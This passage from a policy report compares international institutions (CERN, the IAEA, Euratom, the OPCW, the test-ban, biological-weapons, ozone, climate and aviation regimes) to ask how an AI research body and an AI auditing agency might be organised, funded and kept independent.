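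The voting rules would matter a great deal. If two thirds of the 20 states had to confirm a halt, 14 would have to vote against their own project, and seven could keep it running. If the halt stood unless two thirds voted to lift it, seven could keep the halt in force. Hastings-Woodhouse's board takes this more cautious approach, requiring a supermajority to proceed. The European blueprint might make matters worse by weighting votes partly by investment, which would give the most influence to the countries with the most money in the laboratory.

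Giving the auditing agency a broader membership would help more. If it had 60 members, including the 20 that funded the laboratory, lifting a halt would take 40 votes, so the funders would have to persuade at least 20 others. Countries that would share the danger but not the profits have good reason to be careful. But a rival might vote to prolong a halt just to delay the laboratory, so a halt should expire after a few weeks unless inspectors present evidence for renewing it.

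The agency's budget needs protection as well. Its members could fix contributions for several years at a time, so that none of them could respond to a halt by cutting its funding at the next budget meeting. They could also send officials from different ministries to the two boards. A science minister who had championed the laboratory would be a poor choice to supervise its inspectors, whereas a health or interior minister would have less to lose from a halt. Both ministers would still answer to the same head of government, who might put beating a rival first.

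American pathogen laboratories offer a modest precedent. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helps regulate laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, but it also owns some. The Department of Agriculture, the other regulator, therefore leads inspections of the CDC's laboratories. This means the people who run a laboratory are not in charge of its inspectors, although neither agency is independent of national policy, since the same government funds both.

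Rules for states could also fail to cover a joint laboratory. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that certifies states' jurisdictions instead of individual firms. This works for companies, which are subject to the law of the country they work in. But the founders of an international laboratory might give it legal immunities that could leave the host country's regulator with no right to enter. The founding agreement would have to waive immunity for audits and specify which authority can order the laboratory to stop.

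Inspectors from countries outside the laboratory would be the most independent, but those countries would also have the most to gain from stealing its secrets. Chinese inspectors in a laboratory run by American allies, for example, would have little reason to overlook a dangerous training run, but their hosts would worry about spying. The laboratory would therefore need managed access as much as any company would. It could keep its weights and training methods on the premises and let a team of inspectors from inside and outside the project watch the dangerous-capability tests, with the right to order a short halt. If all the inspectors came from friendly countries, countries outside the project would have little reason to believe their findings.

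## International nuclear institutions: CERN, the IAEA and Euratom

Governments have never built a nuclear laboratory and a nuclear inspectorate to work as a pair, although people who want a "CERN for AI" and an "IAEA for AI" often mention the two together. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, comes closest to such a pairing, but it gets much less attention in writing about AI.

### Separate origins

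CERN began as an attempt to rebuild European science after the war. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints the early documents, starting with a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie to a conference in Lausanne in 1949 and a UNESCO resolution in 1950. Governments agreed on CERN's convention in July 1953, and it came into force on 29 September 1954. President Eisenhower did not propose the IAEA until December 1953, and its Statute came into force on 29 July 1957, according to the IAEA's *Ten Years Old*. CERN's founders therefore could not have planned it as the IAEA's research arm.

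The members were different too. CERN's founders were all European, according to the conference record on the Dutch government site Overheid.nl (1953). The IAEA's Statute, published in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), named twelve states to the commission that prepared the agency's work, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Brazil. Only Belgium, France and the United Kingdom are on both lists.

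A research laboratory can limit its membership to states that get along. CERN, for example, admits a new member only if every existing member agrees, and Chatham House notes that the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An auditing agency, however, needs to include the states that others distrust. If an AI research body and an auditing agency had to have the same members, either the research body would have to admit rivals or the agency would lose the countries most worth inspecting.

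CERN's convention would also be a poor basis for inspections. Members must help to exchange scientific information, but they do not have to disclose anything they think would harm their security. This rule is sensible for a physics laboratory, but it would allow an inspected state to refuse any difficult question on security grounds.

CERN did not become the IAEA's supplier of inspection methods either. The agency gets many of its instruments from national laboratories through support programmes such as the American one, which *Building an Effective Nonproliferation Program* (Stern and Pepper, 2013) describes. Some knowledge about detectors probably passed from particle physics into safeguards, but CERN was never responsible for designing tests for inspectors. The history of CERN and the IAEA therefore doesn't show how a research body and an auditing agency would settle an argument over the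 pathogen test.

### The IAEA's two jobs

The first four functions in the IAEA's Statute promote atomic energy, and the fifth is safeguards. In the text on Overheid.nl, the first four are to support research and practical uses of atomic energy, provide materials and equipment for them, exchange information and train scientists. According to Röhrlich in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, Eisenhower's proposal was meant to share civilian technology and limit the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks and to draw public attention away from its military side. An agency that only inspected would not have served all of these aims.

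The IAEA has separate departments for nuclear energy, nuclear science, safety and security, safeguards, and technical cooperation, which gives member states equipment, training and advice. All of them are under one Director General. The agency also runs laboratories that study radiation technology and environmental safety, according to EBSCO. Its laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, analyse the samples that inspectors collect, so the inspectors have some scientific help within the organisation.

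IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives these figures for 2026:

| Programme | Operational regular budget | Share | All planned resources | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | €171.4 million | 39% | €223.7 million | 29% |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | €47.7 million | 11% | €91.3 million | 12% |
| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | €48.5 million | 11% | €152.8 million | 20% |
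| Safety and security | €42.8 million | 10% | €139.1 million | 18% |
| Management of technical cooperation | €31.1 million | 7% | €34.6 million | 5% |
| Policy and administration | €94.6 million | 22% | €117.3 million | 15% |
| Total | €436.1 million | | €758.9 million | |

Whether the IAEA spends more on verification or promotion depends on whether one counts only its regular budget or all its planned resources. If nuclear power, nuclear techniques and technical cooperation count as promotion, then promotion gets 29% of the regular budget, much less than verification. It gets 37% of all planned resources, much more than verification. The second total includes the technical cooperation projects themselves and about €188 million for which the agency still had to find donors. "Promotion" is also a loose label for these categories, which include cancer care and nuclear waste management.

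The two jobs are also linked politically. The Board of Governors has 35 members and needs a two-thirds majority to set the budget, according to the Statute in Gesetzblatt der DDR, so twelve governors can block it if everyone votes. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gave the inspectors much more work in the 1970s, richer and poorer states agreed that growth in safeguards spending would be linked to growth in the Technical Cooperation Fund. *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (Hibbs, 2017) reports that some participants thought this a cynical compromise. Between 1970 and 1994 the yearly safeguards budget rose from $1.2 million to about $100 million and the fund rose from about $5 million to about $50 million, an increase of roughly 45 cents for each dollar added to safeguards.

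The bargaining continued in May 2026, when the Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries that spoke together with China, said the IAEA's budget should reflect the "equal importance" of peaceful uses, safety and safeguards. It wanted the Technical Cooperation Fund's targets (€98 million for 2027) to change in line with the regular budget. A government that wants more IAEA inspectors should therefore expect to pay for more cancer treatment and crop research too. If an AI agency had a duty to share benefits, its poorer members would probably ask for computing power whenever richer ones asked for more audits.

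Late payments can hurt the IAEA's research and auditing work at the same time. The United States and China together owe 45% of the agency's annual budget and have increasingly paid late, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. In June 2026 the Director General told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, as the EU noted in EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind on its payments.

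Voluntary money fills some gaps, but APLN warns that it can give donors too much influence. For nuclear security, which means protecting material and facilities from theft and sabotage, the agency sought 85% of its planned 2026 resources from donors, compared with 23% for verification. Splitting the IAEA would not make its members pay on time, and it would let a government pay one agency and neglect the other. A government under suspicion would probably neglect the inspectors.

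### Does promotion weaken policing?

Levi (2003), in *A Nuclear Mixed Message*, argued that the membership of the IAEA's Board weakened enforcement. In his view, about half of the members cared more about keeping their own access to nuclear technology than about enforcing the rules strictly, so they were content to let a state develop most of what it needs for a bomb under inspection, even though it could later expel the inspectors and build one. North Korea had exploited this loophole, and Levi feared that Iran might do the same.

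Levi wanted to split the IAEA into two bodies. One would handle policing, with a mandate that also covered searching for the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, and its board would give a strong say to the states most at risk. The other would help poorer countries with whatever energy sources suited them, including gas and coal.

Most of the extra strength in this plan to split the IAEA comes from the wider mandate and the new board. If the 35 states on the current board governed the policing half, they would still want to protect their own nuclear programmes. States could strengthen the inspectors without splitting the agency. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, recommended more authority to inspect, clearer measures of performance and firmer enforcement by the Security Council.

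Hibbs writes that people originally expected the IAEA to inspect nuclear installations for safety, much as it does for safeguards. But no treaty obliged states to accept safety inspections, and the agency gave up on them in the 1970s. After the Fukushima accident, powerful states defeated a proposal that countries formally commit to hosting safety reviews. Safeguards, which the NPT had made a legal obligation, kept growing. The agency had the same promotional duties throughout, so its dual mandate can't explain why safeguards inspections grew and safety inspections didn't. The treaty probably explains much of the difference, although states may also have worried more about their neighbours building bombs than about the safety of their reactors.

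Other critics object to the assistance itself. CounterPunch's *The IAEA Cannot Both Police Proliferation and Promote Nuclear Power* (2024) argues that promoting civil nuclear energy inherently thwarts efforts to stop the spread of weapons. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) hypothesise more narrowly that some technical cooperation makes a weapons programme cheaper. The effect is hard to establish from the record because a government that already wants a bomb has more reason to ask for help with the relevant technology.

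Hymans (2011) argues almost the reverse, that civil cooperation may often "subtly but seriously" hold back developing countries' capacity to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) explains the limited damage differently, giving much of the credit to governments that feared the spread of weapons and intervened to prevent it. If so, promotion has been fairly safe partly because governments policed it. This is a good reason to have strong inspectors, but they could work in either a combined or a separate agency.

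Defenders of the dual mandate reply that promotion attracts member states. According to Hibbs, the great majority of members belong to the IAEA mainly for its technical cooperation. Hibbs also doubts that the agency promotes nuclear power recklessly. Before a seminar in 2006, the head of an East African delegation said that his country aimed to have its first nuclear plant in ten years. Four days later, he thought it would need thirty. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that an agency that understands a technology can discourage its adoption as well as promote it.

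States can join the IAEA without accepting its full safeguards, which weakens the argument for keeping technical cooperation and inspections in one agency. The NPT requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, whether or not they value technical cooperation, and Article IV promises cooperation on peaceful uses. One agency could carry out the inspections and another could provide the cooperation. Technical cooperation is also an uneven incentive, because most of the assistance goes to states that are already moderately developed.

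AI has no equivalent of the NPT, so an agreement that set up separate research and auditing bodies would itself have to specify what states get in return for complying. For example, it could give a state access to the research body's computers only while the auditing agency finds that the state is complying.

### Euratom: research and inspection under one treaty

Six western European states signed the Euratom Treaty in March 1957. Article 8 required the Commission, Euratom's executive, to set up a Joint Nuclear Research Centre, and Chapter 7 made the same Commission responsible for safeguards. The centre is now the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, and much of its work is unrelated to nuclear energy.

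Euratom's inspectors check that companies use nuclear material as declared. The treaty does not forbid nuclear weapons, so France could build them, but a French company could not secretly divert material it had declared for civilian use. The rules bind companies directly, and under Article 83 the Commission can punish violations with anything from a warning to the removal of nuclear material. In this respect Euratom is more like a national regulator than like the IAEA, which has to deal with governments and leave punishment mostly to them.

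The inspectors belong to the Commission's Directorate-General for Energy. The JRC is a separate directorate-general and answers to a different commissioner. Its scientists cannot overrule an inspector's finding, and the inspectors do not run the laboratories. A serious dispute between the two departments would go to the commissioners, who decide together.

The scientists and inspectors still work closely. The Joint Research Centre analyses nuclear samples for safeguards, trains inspectors and has a laboratory at the French reprocessing plant at La Hague, where spent fuel is dissolved to recover plutonium and uranium. According to the European Commission, its Euratom research programme is meant partly to help implement the Euratom Treaty's safeguards chapter, and had nearly €1.4 billion for 2021–2025. That money also had to cover fusion energy, reactor safety and radiation protection, so better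 instruments for inspectors presumably have to compete with expensive physics research for funding.

The more obvious conflict of interest is within the Commission's energy department, which handles both nuclear energy policy and inspections. Article 40 of the treaty requires the Commission to publish programmes that encourage and coordinate nuclear investment, most recently the *Nuclear Illustrative Programme presented under Article 40 of the Euratom Treaty* (2026). Euratom's inspectors are therefore organisationally closer to the people who plan for nuclear power than to the scientists who help with inspections. An AI agency could easily end up the same way if its founders focused on separating researchers from inspectors and forgot about the officials in charge of industrial policy.

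Some evidence about how well Euratom works is available, mostly from the Commission itself. In 2022 it evaluated the safeguards rules it had adopted in 2005. The European Commission (2025) reports that the rules had succeeded in practice but had gradually become less effective, mostly because of technological progress and changes in the nuclear sector. New rules have applied since July 2025. Having a large research centre in the same organisation evidently did not keep the rules up to date. The Commission can change the rules only with the approval of the Council, where member governments sit, and the new text runs to 131 pages with its annexes. AI rules would become outdated much faster, so an agency would need the power to revise the technical parts without reopening the whole agreement.

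None of Euratom's members is known to have built nuclear weapons in secret from the others, but this is weak evidence that the inspections work, because most members also had American protection and commitments under the NPT.

Other countries do not have to rely on Euratom's inspections alone, because the IAEA also inspects in the EU. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), Anne-Friederike Mildenstein explains how the two systems work together. Similarly, if European governments put an AI laboratory and its inspectors under the same Commission, American and Chinese officials would probably want to send their own inspectors or have an agency with wider membership do the inspections.

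The JRC also helps inspectors outside its own organisation. The Commission has a support programme for IAEA safeguards, as the EEAS notes, and the JRC does much of the programme's work. People tend to imagine this relationship between CERN and the IAEA, with a multinational research body developing methods for an inspectorate it does not control.

### What AI researchers take from the IAEA

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. The IAEA is a frequent model, but many of the works advise against copying it directly. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies do most of the development, and governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is. Hatz cites Law and Ho (2023), *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, among those who doubt that any existing institution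 can simply be copied. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it shows what would not work.

Some of the differences favour AI inspectors. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use items that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An agency could therefore count chips at the factory more easily than nuclear inspectors can track specialised equipment, though finding the chips after resale would be harder than counting them.

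Röhrlich also questions the claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most nuclear crises were about where that line was. Governments also tended to adopt the inspection tools they could agree on, which were not always the hardest to cheat. States would probably bargain over the passing score on the pathogen test in much the same way, however good the science behind it was.

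*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses in state evaluation, the roughly annual review of whether a country is keeping its commitments. Krawec takes no position on whether AI needs its own IAEA. Analysts at the agency combine the state's reports with what inspectors collect and other information, such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. A state that files false reports therefore has to make all the other evidence consistent with them.

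Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail and rates how feasible each would be for AI:

- The IAEA's Open Source Information System searches the web for nuclear keywords and adds new items twice a day. Analysts check the entries for their assigned countries, which takes them between five minutes and an hour daily. Krawec rates an AI version highly feasible, because independent researchers could track model releases, patents and chip shipments without anyone's permission.
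- States can voluntarily report more than their agreements require, such as extra trade data. AI developers could likewise publish more about incidents and audits. Krawec rates this as moderately feasible, since it depends on the companies' goodwill.
- States must give the IAEA itemised lists of the nuclear material at each facility. Similar lists of the hardware in data centres get a low rating for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

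These ratings suggest a sensible way to divide the work. A research body could start collecting public information before any treaty existed. Only an auditing agency could demand hardware lists, and it would have to keep them confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations.

A made-up example shows why the agency would need to evaluate whole countries as well as single sites. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 40,000 chips, receives 12,000 and ships out 3,000. It should have 49,000, but inspectors count 48,500. At the speed assumed earlier for a single chip (4 × 10^14 useful operations a second), the missing 500 would need

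10^26 / (500 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 × 10^8 seconds

or about 16 years, for a training run at the threshold. Inspectors who looked only at this site might reasonably blame poor record-keeping. But if 20 sites in the same country had each lost 500 chips, somebody could have 10,000 of them, enough for the same run in nine and a half months. Noticing the pattern takes bookkeeping and intelligence analysis, and a safety research body would have little to contribute to either.

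Krawec does see a need for research on verification. No existing international initiative focuses on it, so the paper recommends starting one, perhaps within the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, to study how to measure computation and audit models' behaviour. The initiative would also develop the standards inspectors need to identify violations, so the research would come before the inspectorate. Krawec also suggests studying whether AI could have something like the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which would bring back the dual mandate.

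Good tools would not be enough if a state refused to admit inspectors. Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that an international AI agency could not prevent international crises over AI by itself. In February 2026, the IAEA stopped all in-field verification in Iran. APLN reported that by September inspections were continuing at the Bushehr power plant, while inspectors waited to return to other facilities.

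### How separate the nuclear institutions are

CERN and the IAEA are legally separate organisations, but they are a poor example of separating research from auditing because CERN does not study what the IAEA inspects. Within the IAEA, inspectors work separately from the departments that promote nuclear technology, but share a budget and a Director General with them.

Like the IAEA, Euratom has separate organs within one organisation, but it is the better precedent for AI because one of them is a real research centre. Its separation is also somewhat stronger, since its scientists and inspectors answer to different commissioners. Neither organisation lets the same team write a test, run it and judge the result. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would have come closer to combining these tasks, but governments never created it.

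The JRC's work for the IAEA is the best nuclear example of cooperation between separate organisations. The conditions are favourable because the IAEA has many other suppliers and enough expertise to reject a bad instrument. A new AI auditing agency that relied on a single research body for its tests would have neither advantage.

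## Chemical, biological, test-ban, environmental and aviation regimes

Governments have also had to connect scientists with inspectors in civil aviation and in the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear tests, the ozone layer and the climate. The same four questions apply to each regime: who produces the science, who checks compliance, who decides whether a state has broken the rules, and how these bodies are linked.

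Some scientific bodies do new research by running experiments, taking measurements or building instruments. Others assess existing research and advise governments on its implications. A "CERN for AI" would do new research, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a common model for an international AI science body, only assesses it. An assessment body has no expensive equipment and few secrets, so keeping it separate from inspectors has little downside. The IPCC's record is therefore weaker evidence about a joint laboratory than it may seem.

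### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. Its Article VIII creates the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has three organs. All member states sit in a Conference, 41 of them sit on an Executive Council, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General does the daily work. The inspectors are a unit of the Secretariat.

The OPCW also has a Scientific Advisory Board, whose members do not represent their governments. The Board assesses scientific developments, such as new ways of making chemicals, and has no authority over inspections. But the Director-General appoints its members, in consultation with states, and also supervises the inspectors. A Director-General who disliked criticism of the inspection methods could choose advisers unlikely to offer it.

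Governments decide on breaches. The Secretariat first tries to resolve any doubt with the state concerned and informs the Council if it can't. The Council can ask the state to correct the problem by a deadline, refer the matter to the Conference or, in grave and urgent cases, take it directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Substantive decisions need the votes of two thirds of all Council members, or 28, so 14 members can block one by voting against it or abstaining.

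Syria's case shows how slowly an investigation can lead to a penalty. In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in Ltamenah in March 2017. The Conference, made up of member governments, suspended Syria's voting rights a year later, a modest penalty that came four years after the attacks.

The OPCW practice most worth copying for AI is its use of outside laboratories. At least two designated laboratories must analyse any samples that inspectors send away. A laboratory earns this status through accreditation and regular proficiency tests, which cover the chemical analysis, the reporting and the chain of custody, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. In the tests, it must identify the chemicals in samples whose contents it does not know. One assisting laboratory prepares the test samples and a different one evaluates the results.

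The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries. Each must normally take a test at least once a year, and its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. Four of the 29 were under suspension in March 2026 and could not receive real samples. Four laboratories, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, had a C or a D among their last three grades. The OPCW enforces its standard even against laboratories in rich and influential countries.

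Most of the 29 are military or defence institutes, so they are hardly independent of their governments. China, Russia and the United States each have two, and Iran has one. The OPCW makes up for this partly by using more than one laboratory and by not disclosing which ones worked on a case. Suppose that each laboratory wrongly reports a banned chemical in 1% of clean samples and misses it in 5% of contaminated ones. If the OPCW accepted a finding only when two laboratories agreed, and their errors were independent, the rates would be

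false alarms: 0.01² = 0.01%

misses: 1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%

The rates are made up, but the trade-off is real. A second opinion protects innocent states very well and makes it somewhat easier to cheat. The laboratories' errors may also not be independent, because a flaw in a method they share could mislead both.

An AI agency could use the same system for the pathogen test. The research body would build several models with known abilities, and the agency would have national institutes test them without knowing which was which. Institutes that got the answers wrong would lose the right to test real models until they improved. At least two institutes from rival countries would then examine each frontier model, which would ease some of the suspicion about an American institute judging American models. The main difficulty is that a developer will not want copies of its weights in several countries,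 whereas inspectors can split a chemical sample and post it, so the institutes' staff would probably have to work on the developer's premises.

The OPCW has also been adding research of its own. After more than 25 years of inspections, it still wanted more scientific capacity in-house, even with excellent outside help. Its laboratory is now in a new building, which the OPCW's *Centre for Chemistry and Technology* describes as an upgrade to its research and analytical capabilities. SIPRI (2024) recommends that the centre run projects that build on the Advisory Board's work, involve industry in research, and develop skills in laboratories beyond the designated ones.

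### Nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so or, in Russia's case, have withdrawn their ratification. A preparatory commission in Vienna nevertheless runs most of the monitoring system that the Group of Scientific Experts helped to design. The full plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

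National institutes and universities do most of the research. Host countries operate the monitoring stations, which send their recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna. The centre publishes lists of events for member states and uses standard criteria to screen out those that look natural. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty leaves it to states, rather than the centre, to judge whether any remaining event was a nuclear test. Once the treaty is in force, a state could also request an on-site inspection, which 30 of the executive council's 51 members would have to approve.

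Under this arrangement, the organisation never has to accuse a member, so members have less reason to put pressure on it. Members also get the raw data, so a government that distrusts the centre's analysis can do its own. But a country with few seismologists has to rely on an ally or on advice from Vienna, and a powerful state can more easily dispute an inconvenient event if no international body has said what it was.

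The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. This is good evidence that the instruments work, but North Korea announced the tests, so the detections did not show how states would settle a dispute. In August 2019, however, several Russian stations stopped sending data in the days after a fatal explosion at a Russian missile test site, and Russian officials said that sending it was voluntary.

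Under the test-ban treaty, states can draw their own conclusions from shared seismic recordings, but an AI agency's raw sensor data would contain too many secrets to share. Other governments would have to trust the agency's summary, so in practice the agency would make the judgement.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without inspectors or a standing scientific body. A state that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001. The convention's support unit in Geneva has four staff, one of them in a temporary post.

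In 2022 the member states set up a working group to strengthen the convention. They asked it to recommend two new mechanisms, one to review science and technology and another to promote international cooperation in peaceful biology. Compliance was also on the group's agenda, but the states did not promise a mechanism for it.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would limit the science mechanism to advice. Every state could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would pass its findings to a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts. The Review Group would meet for four days a year and the Committee for six, so neither could do much more than assess existing work. The chair based the proposed reporting powers on those of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025).

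The draft's only proposal on compliance was another working group. The group would discuss inspections, compulsory declarations and perhaps a new agency, and would report by the review conference after next, due in 2032. States might wait until then for recommendations on a compliance system, even if everything went well.

The latest completed session took place in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. Delegates agreed that the Review Group would report to states every year and that the five-yearly review conference would receive a compilation, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They also discussed, but did not settle, what to do about an expert who failed to declare a conflict of interest. On the last day, they agreed on how to replace members of the Reporting Committee, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*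 (2026).

Delegates made less progress on compliance. They accepted wording on what the next working group would discuss. According to a United Nations transcript, the wording follows the convention's prohibitions, covering activities, then biological agents and toxins, then equipment and means of delivery. During the week the United States had questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. The chair also set aside two disputes that affected much of the report: where the new bodies would need consensus, and how much the annual meeting of member states could decide.

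By the end of the session, 93.5% of the draft had formal or informal agreement. That figure overstates how close the talks were to success, because all of the agreement was provisional and any state could block the final report. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that states remained deeply divided over export controls. Some wanted easier access to biological materials and technology, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse to export them.

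The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention still had no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

The negotiators have made much more progress on a science body than on a compliance system, probably because governments find advice less threatening than inspections. But they have tied the science mechanism to the one for international cooperation, and in August they reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other. A dispute about exports could therefore block a scientific committee that hardly anyone opposes in principle. AI negotiators could face the same problem if poorer countries made their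 support for a research body conditional on access to chips.

### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. At least every four years, three panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of alternatives. States report their own production and trade to a secretariat. An Implementation Committee of ten member states examines apparent breaches, and the Meeting of the Parties, which includes all members, decides what to do. The panels and the Committee report to the Meeting, but the panels have no part in judging a country's compliance.

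A violation in the 2010s showed that checking what states report can miss banned production. Countries had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010, and reported production was close to zero. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration found that global emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, and inferred that someone was probably making the gas again. A year later another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China. China tightened its enforcement, and emissions soon fell.

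The Implementation Committee could hardly have discovered this, because nobody had reported the production. Researchers found it with air measurements they were already making, and they did not need a government's permission to publish. This is a good argument for letting researchers report suspicious results independently of the auditors. It is less useful for deciding whether research should be in a separate international body, since national agencies and universities did the work. AI researchers would also have more difficulty making such a discovery, because a training run does not release a gas that they can measure from abroad.

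In the climate regime, the scientists and the compliance bodies are more separate. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, before there was a climate treaty. It assesses published research but does none of its own. Governments then approve its summaries line by line. Their approval role gives them a stake in the conclusions but also lets them argue over the wording, so the IPCC is more independent of the compliance bodies than of states.

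Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, states report on their emissions and their progress towards the targets they set themselves. Teams of experts review the reports but may not judge whether a target is ambitious enough. A committee of twelve experts can take up a case when a state has not submitted a required report. The agreement requires this committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so it can help a state comply and record the state's non-compliance, but it can't punish the state.

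An IPCC task force writes guidelines for calculating national emissions. States use them to prepare their reports, and reviewers use them to check those reports. The task force does not decide whether a particular country applied the guidelines honestly. An AI research body could similarly write the rules for counting training operations, although it would have to revise them much more often.

The earlier Kyoto Protocol drew on the same IPCC but had a tougher compliance system, including an enforcement branch. In 2008 that branch suspended Greece from emissions trading for some months because the country's system for calculating emissions was inadequate. But Canada, which was on course to miss its target by a wide margin, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Kyoto's compliance system had penalties and the later one did not because of what governments were willing to accept. The separation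 of the science body can't explain the difference, since it was equally separate under both agreements.

### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets safety standards for international flights. Manufacturers, universities and national agencies such as NASA do most of the research behind these standards. Experts nominated by states and industry turn the research into draft standards, and ICAO's Council of 36 states adopts them.

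Since 1999 ICAO has also audited its members. Its auditors check whether a country's aviation authority has the laws, staff and procedures to oversee its airlines. They leave individual airlines to national authorities. Similarly, the plan by Trager and colleagues would certify jurisdictions instead of AI companies. If ICAO's auditors find a serious problem that the country does not fix in time, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern".

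ICAO has few penalties of its own, but other countries can restrict flights. After auditors found problems in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding routes. ICAO published its concern in June, and in December the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which prevented Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand rebuilt its aviation authority, and ICAO withdrew the concern in 2017. An AI agency could work similarly if other states refused to buy services from a country with a bad audit or to sell it chips. This would work less well against the countries that make the best chips and models.

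ICAO both writes the standards and audits states against them, so its auditors might be slow to notice that a standard is bad. Separate accident investigations partly make up for this. Annex 13 to ICAO's founding convention requires each member to have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator. The investigators' only purpose is to prevent future accidents, and they may not apportion blame or liability. They can make safety recommendations but can't force a regulator to follow them.

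The US National Transportation Safety Board left the Department of Transportation in 1975. Until then, its investigators had shared a department with the FAA, a regulator they might need to criticise. American law keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which probably makes companies and pilots more willing to cooperate. Prosecutors and courts have to establish fault with their own evidence.

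After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, Indonesian investigators found faults in the aircraft's design, including a flight-control system that relied on a single sensor, and weaknesses in its certification by the FAA, the US regulator. Their final report came a year after the crash, and by then a second 737 MAX had crashed in Ethiopia. Independent investigators can expose a regulator's mistake, but only after an accident, and perhaps too late to prevent the next one.

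An AI regime could have a separate investigator too. If a model passed the pathogen test and then helped someone make a pathogen, the investigator would find out why the test had missed the danger, so the test's designers and the auditors would not have to judge their own work. This would help even if one agency did both research and auditing. The investigator would need the right to see the developer's records and the agency's files, and enough expertise to understand both.

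### Counting the precedents

| Regime | Who produces the science | Who checks compliance | Who decides on a breach | How the bodies are linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Advisory Board assesses; national laboratories and, on a small scale, the OPCW do new work | OPCW inspectors, with help from designated laboratories | Executive Council and Conference | Board and inspectors are in one organisation, which also tests the outside laboratories |
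| Nuclear tests | National institutes and universities do new research | Monitoring network and data centre; on-site inspectors once the treaty is in force | Member states | States receive the data and analyse it themselves |
| Biological weapons | No standing body; an advisory mechanism is under negotiation | Nobody | No dedicated body; states can complain to the UN Security Council | No bodies to link yet |
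| Ozone | Three panels assess; national agencies and universities do new research | Secretariat and Implementation Committee | Meeting of the Parties | Panels and Committee report to the same Meeting |
| Climate (Paris Agreement) | IPCC assesses; national agencies and universities do new research | Expert reviewers and a compliance committee | The committee can make findings but can't punish | Separate organisations; reviewers use IPCC methods |
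| Aviation | National agencies, universities and manufacturers do new research; accident investigators examine failures | ICAO audits states, which oversee airlines | ICAO publishes serious concerns; other states restrict flights | ICAO writes the standards and does the audits; investigators make recommendations |

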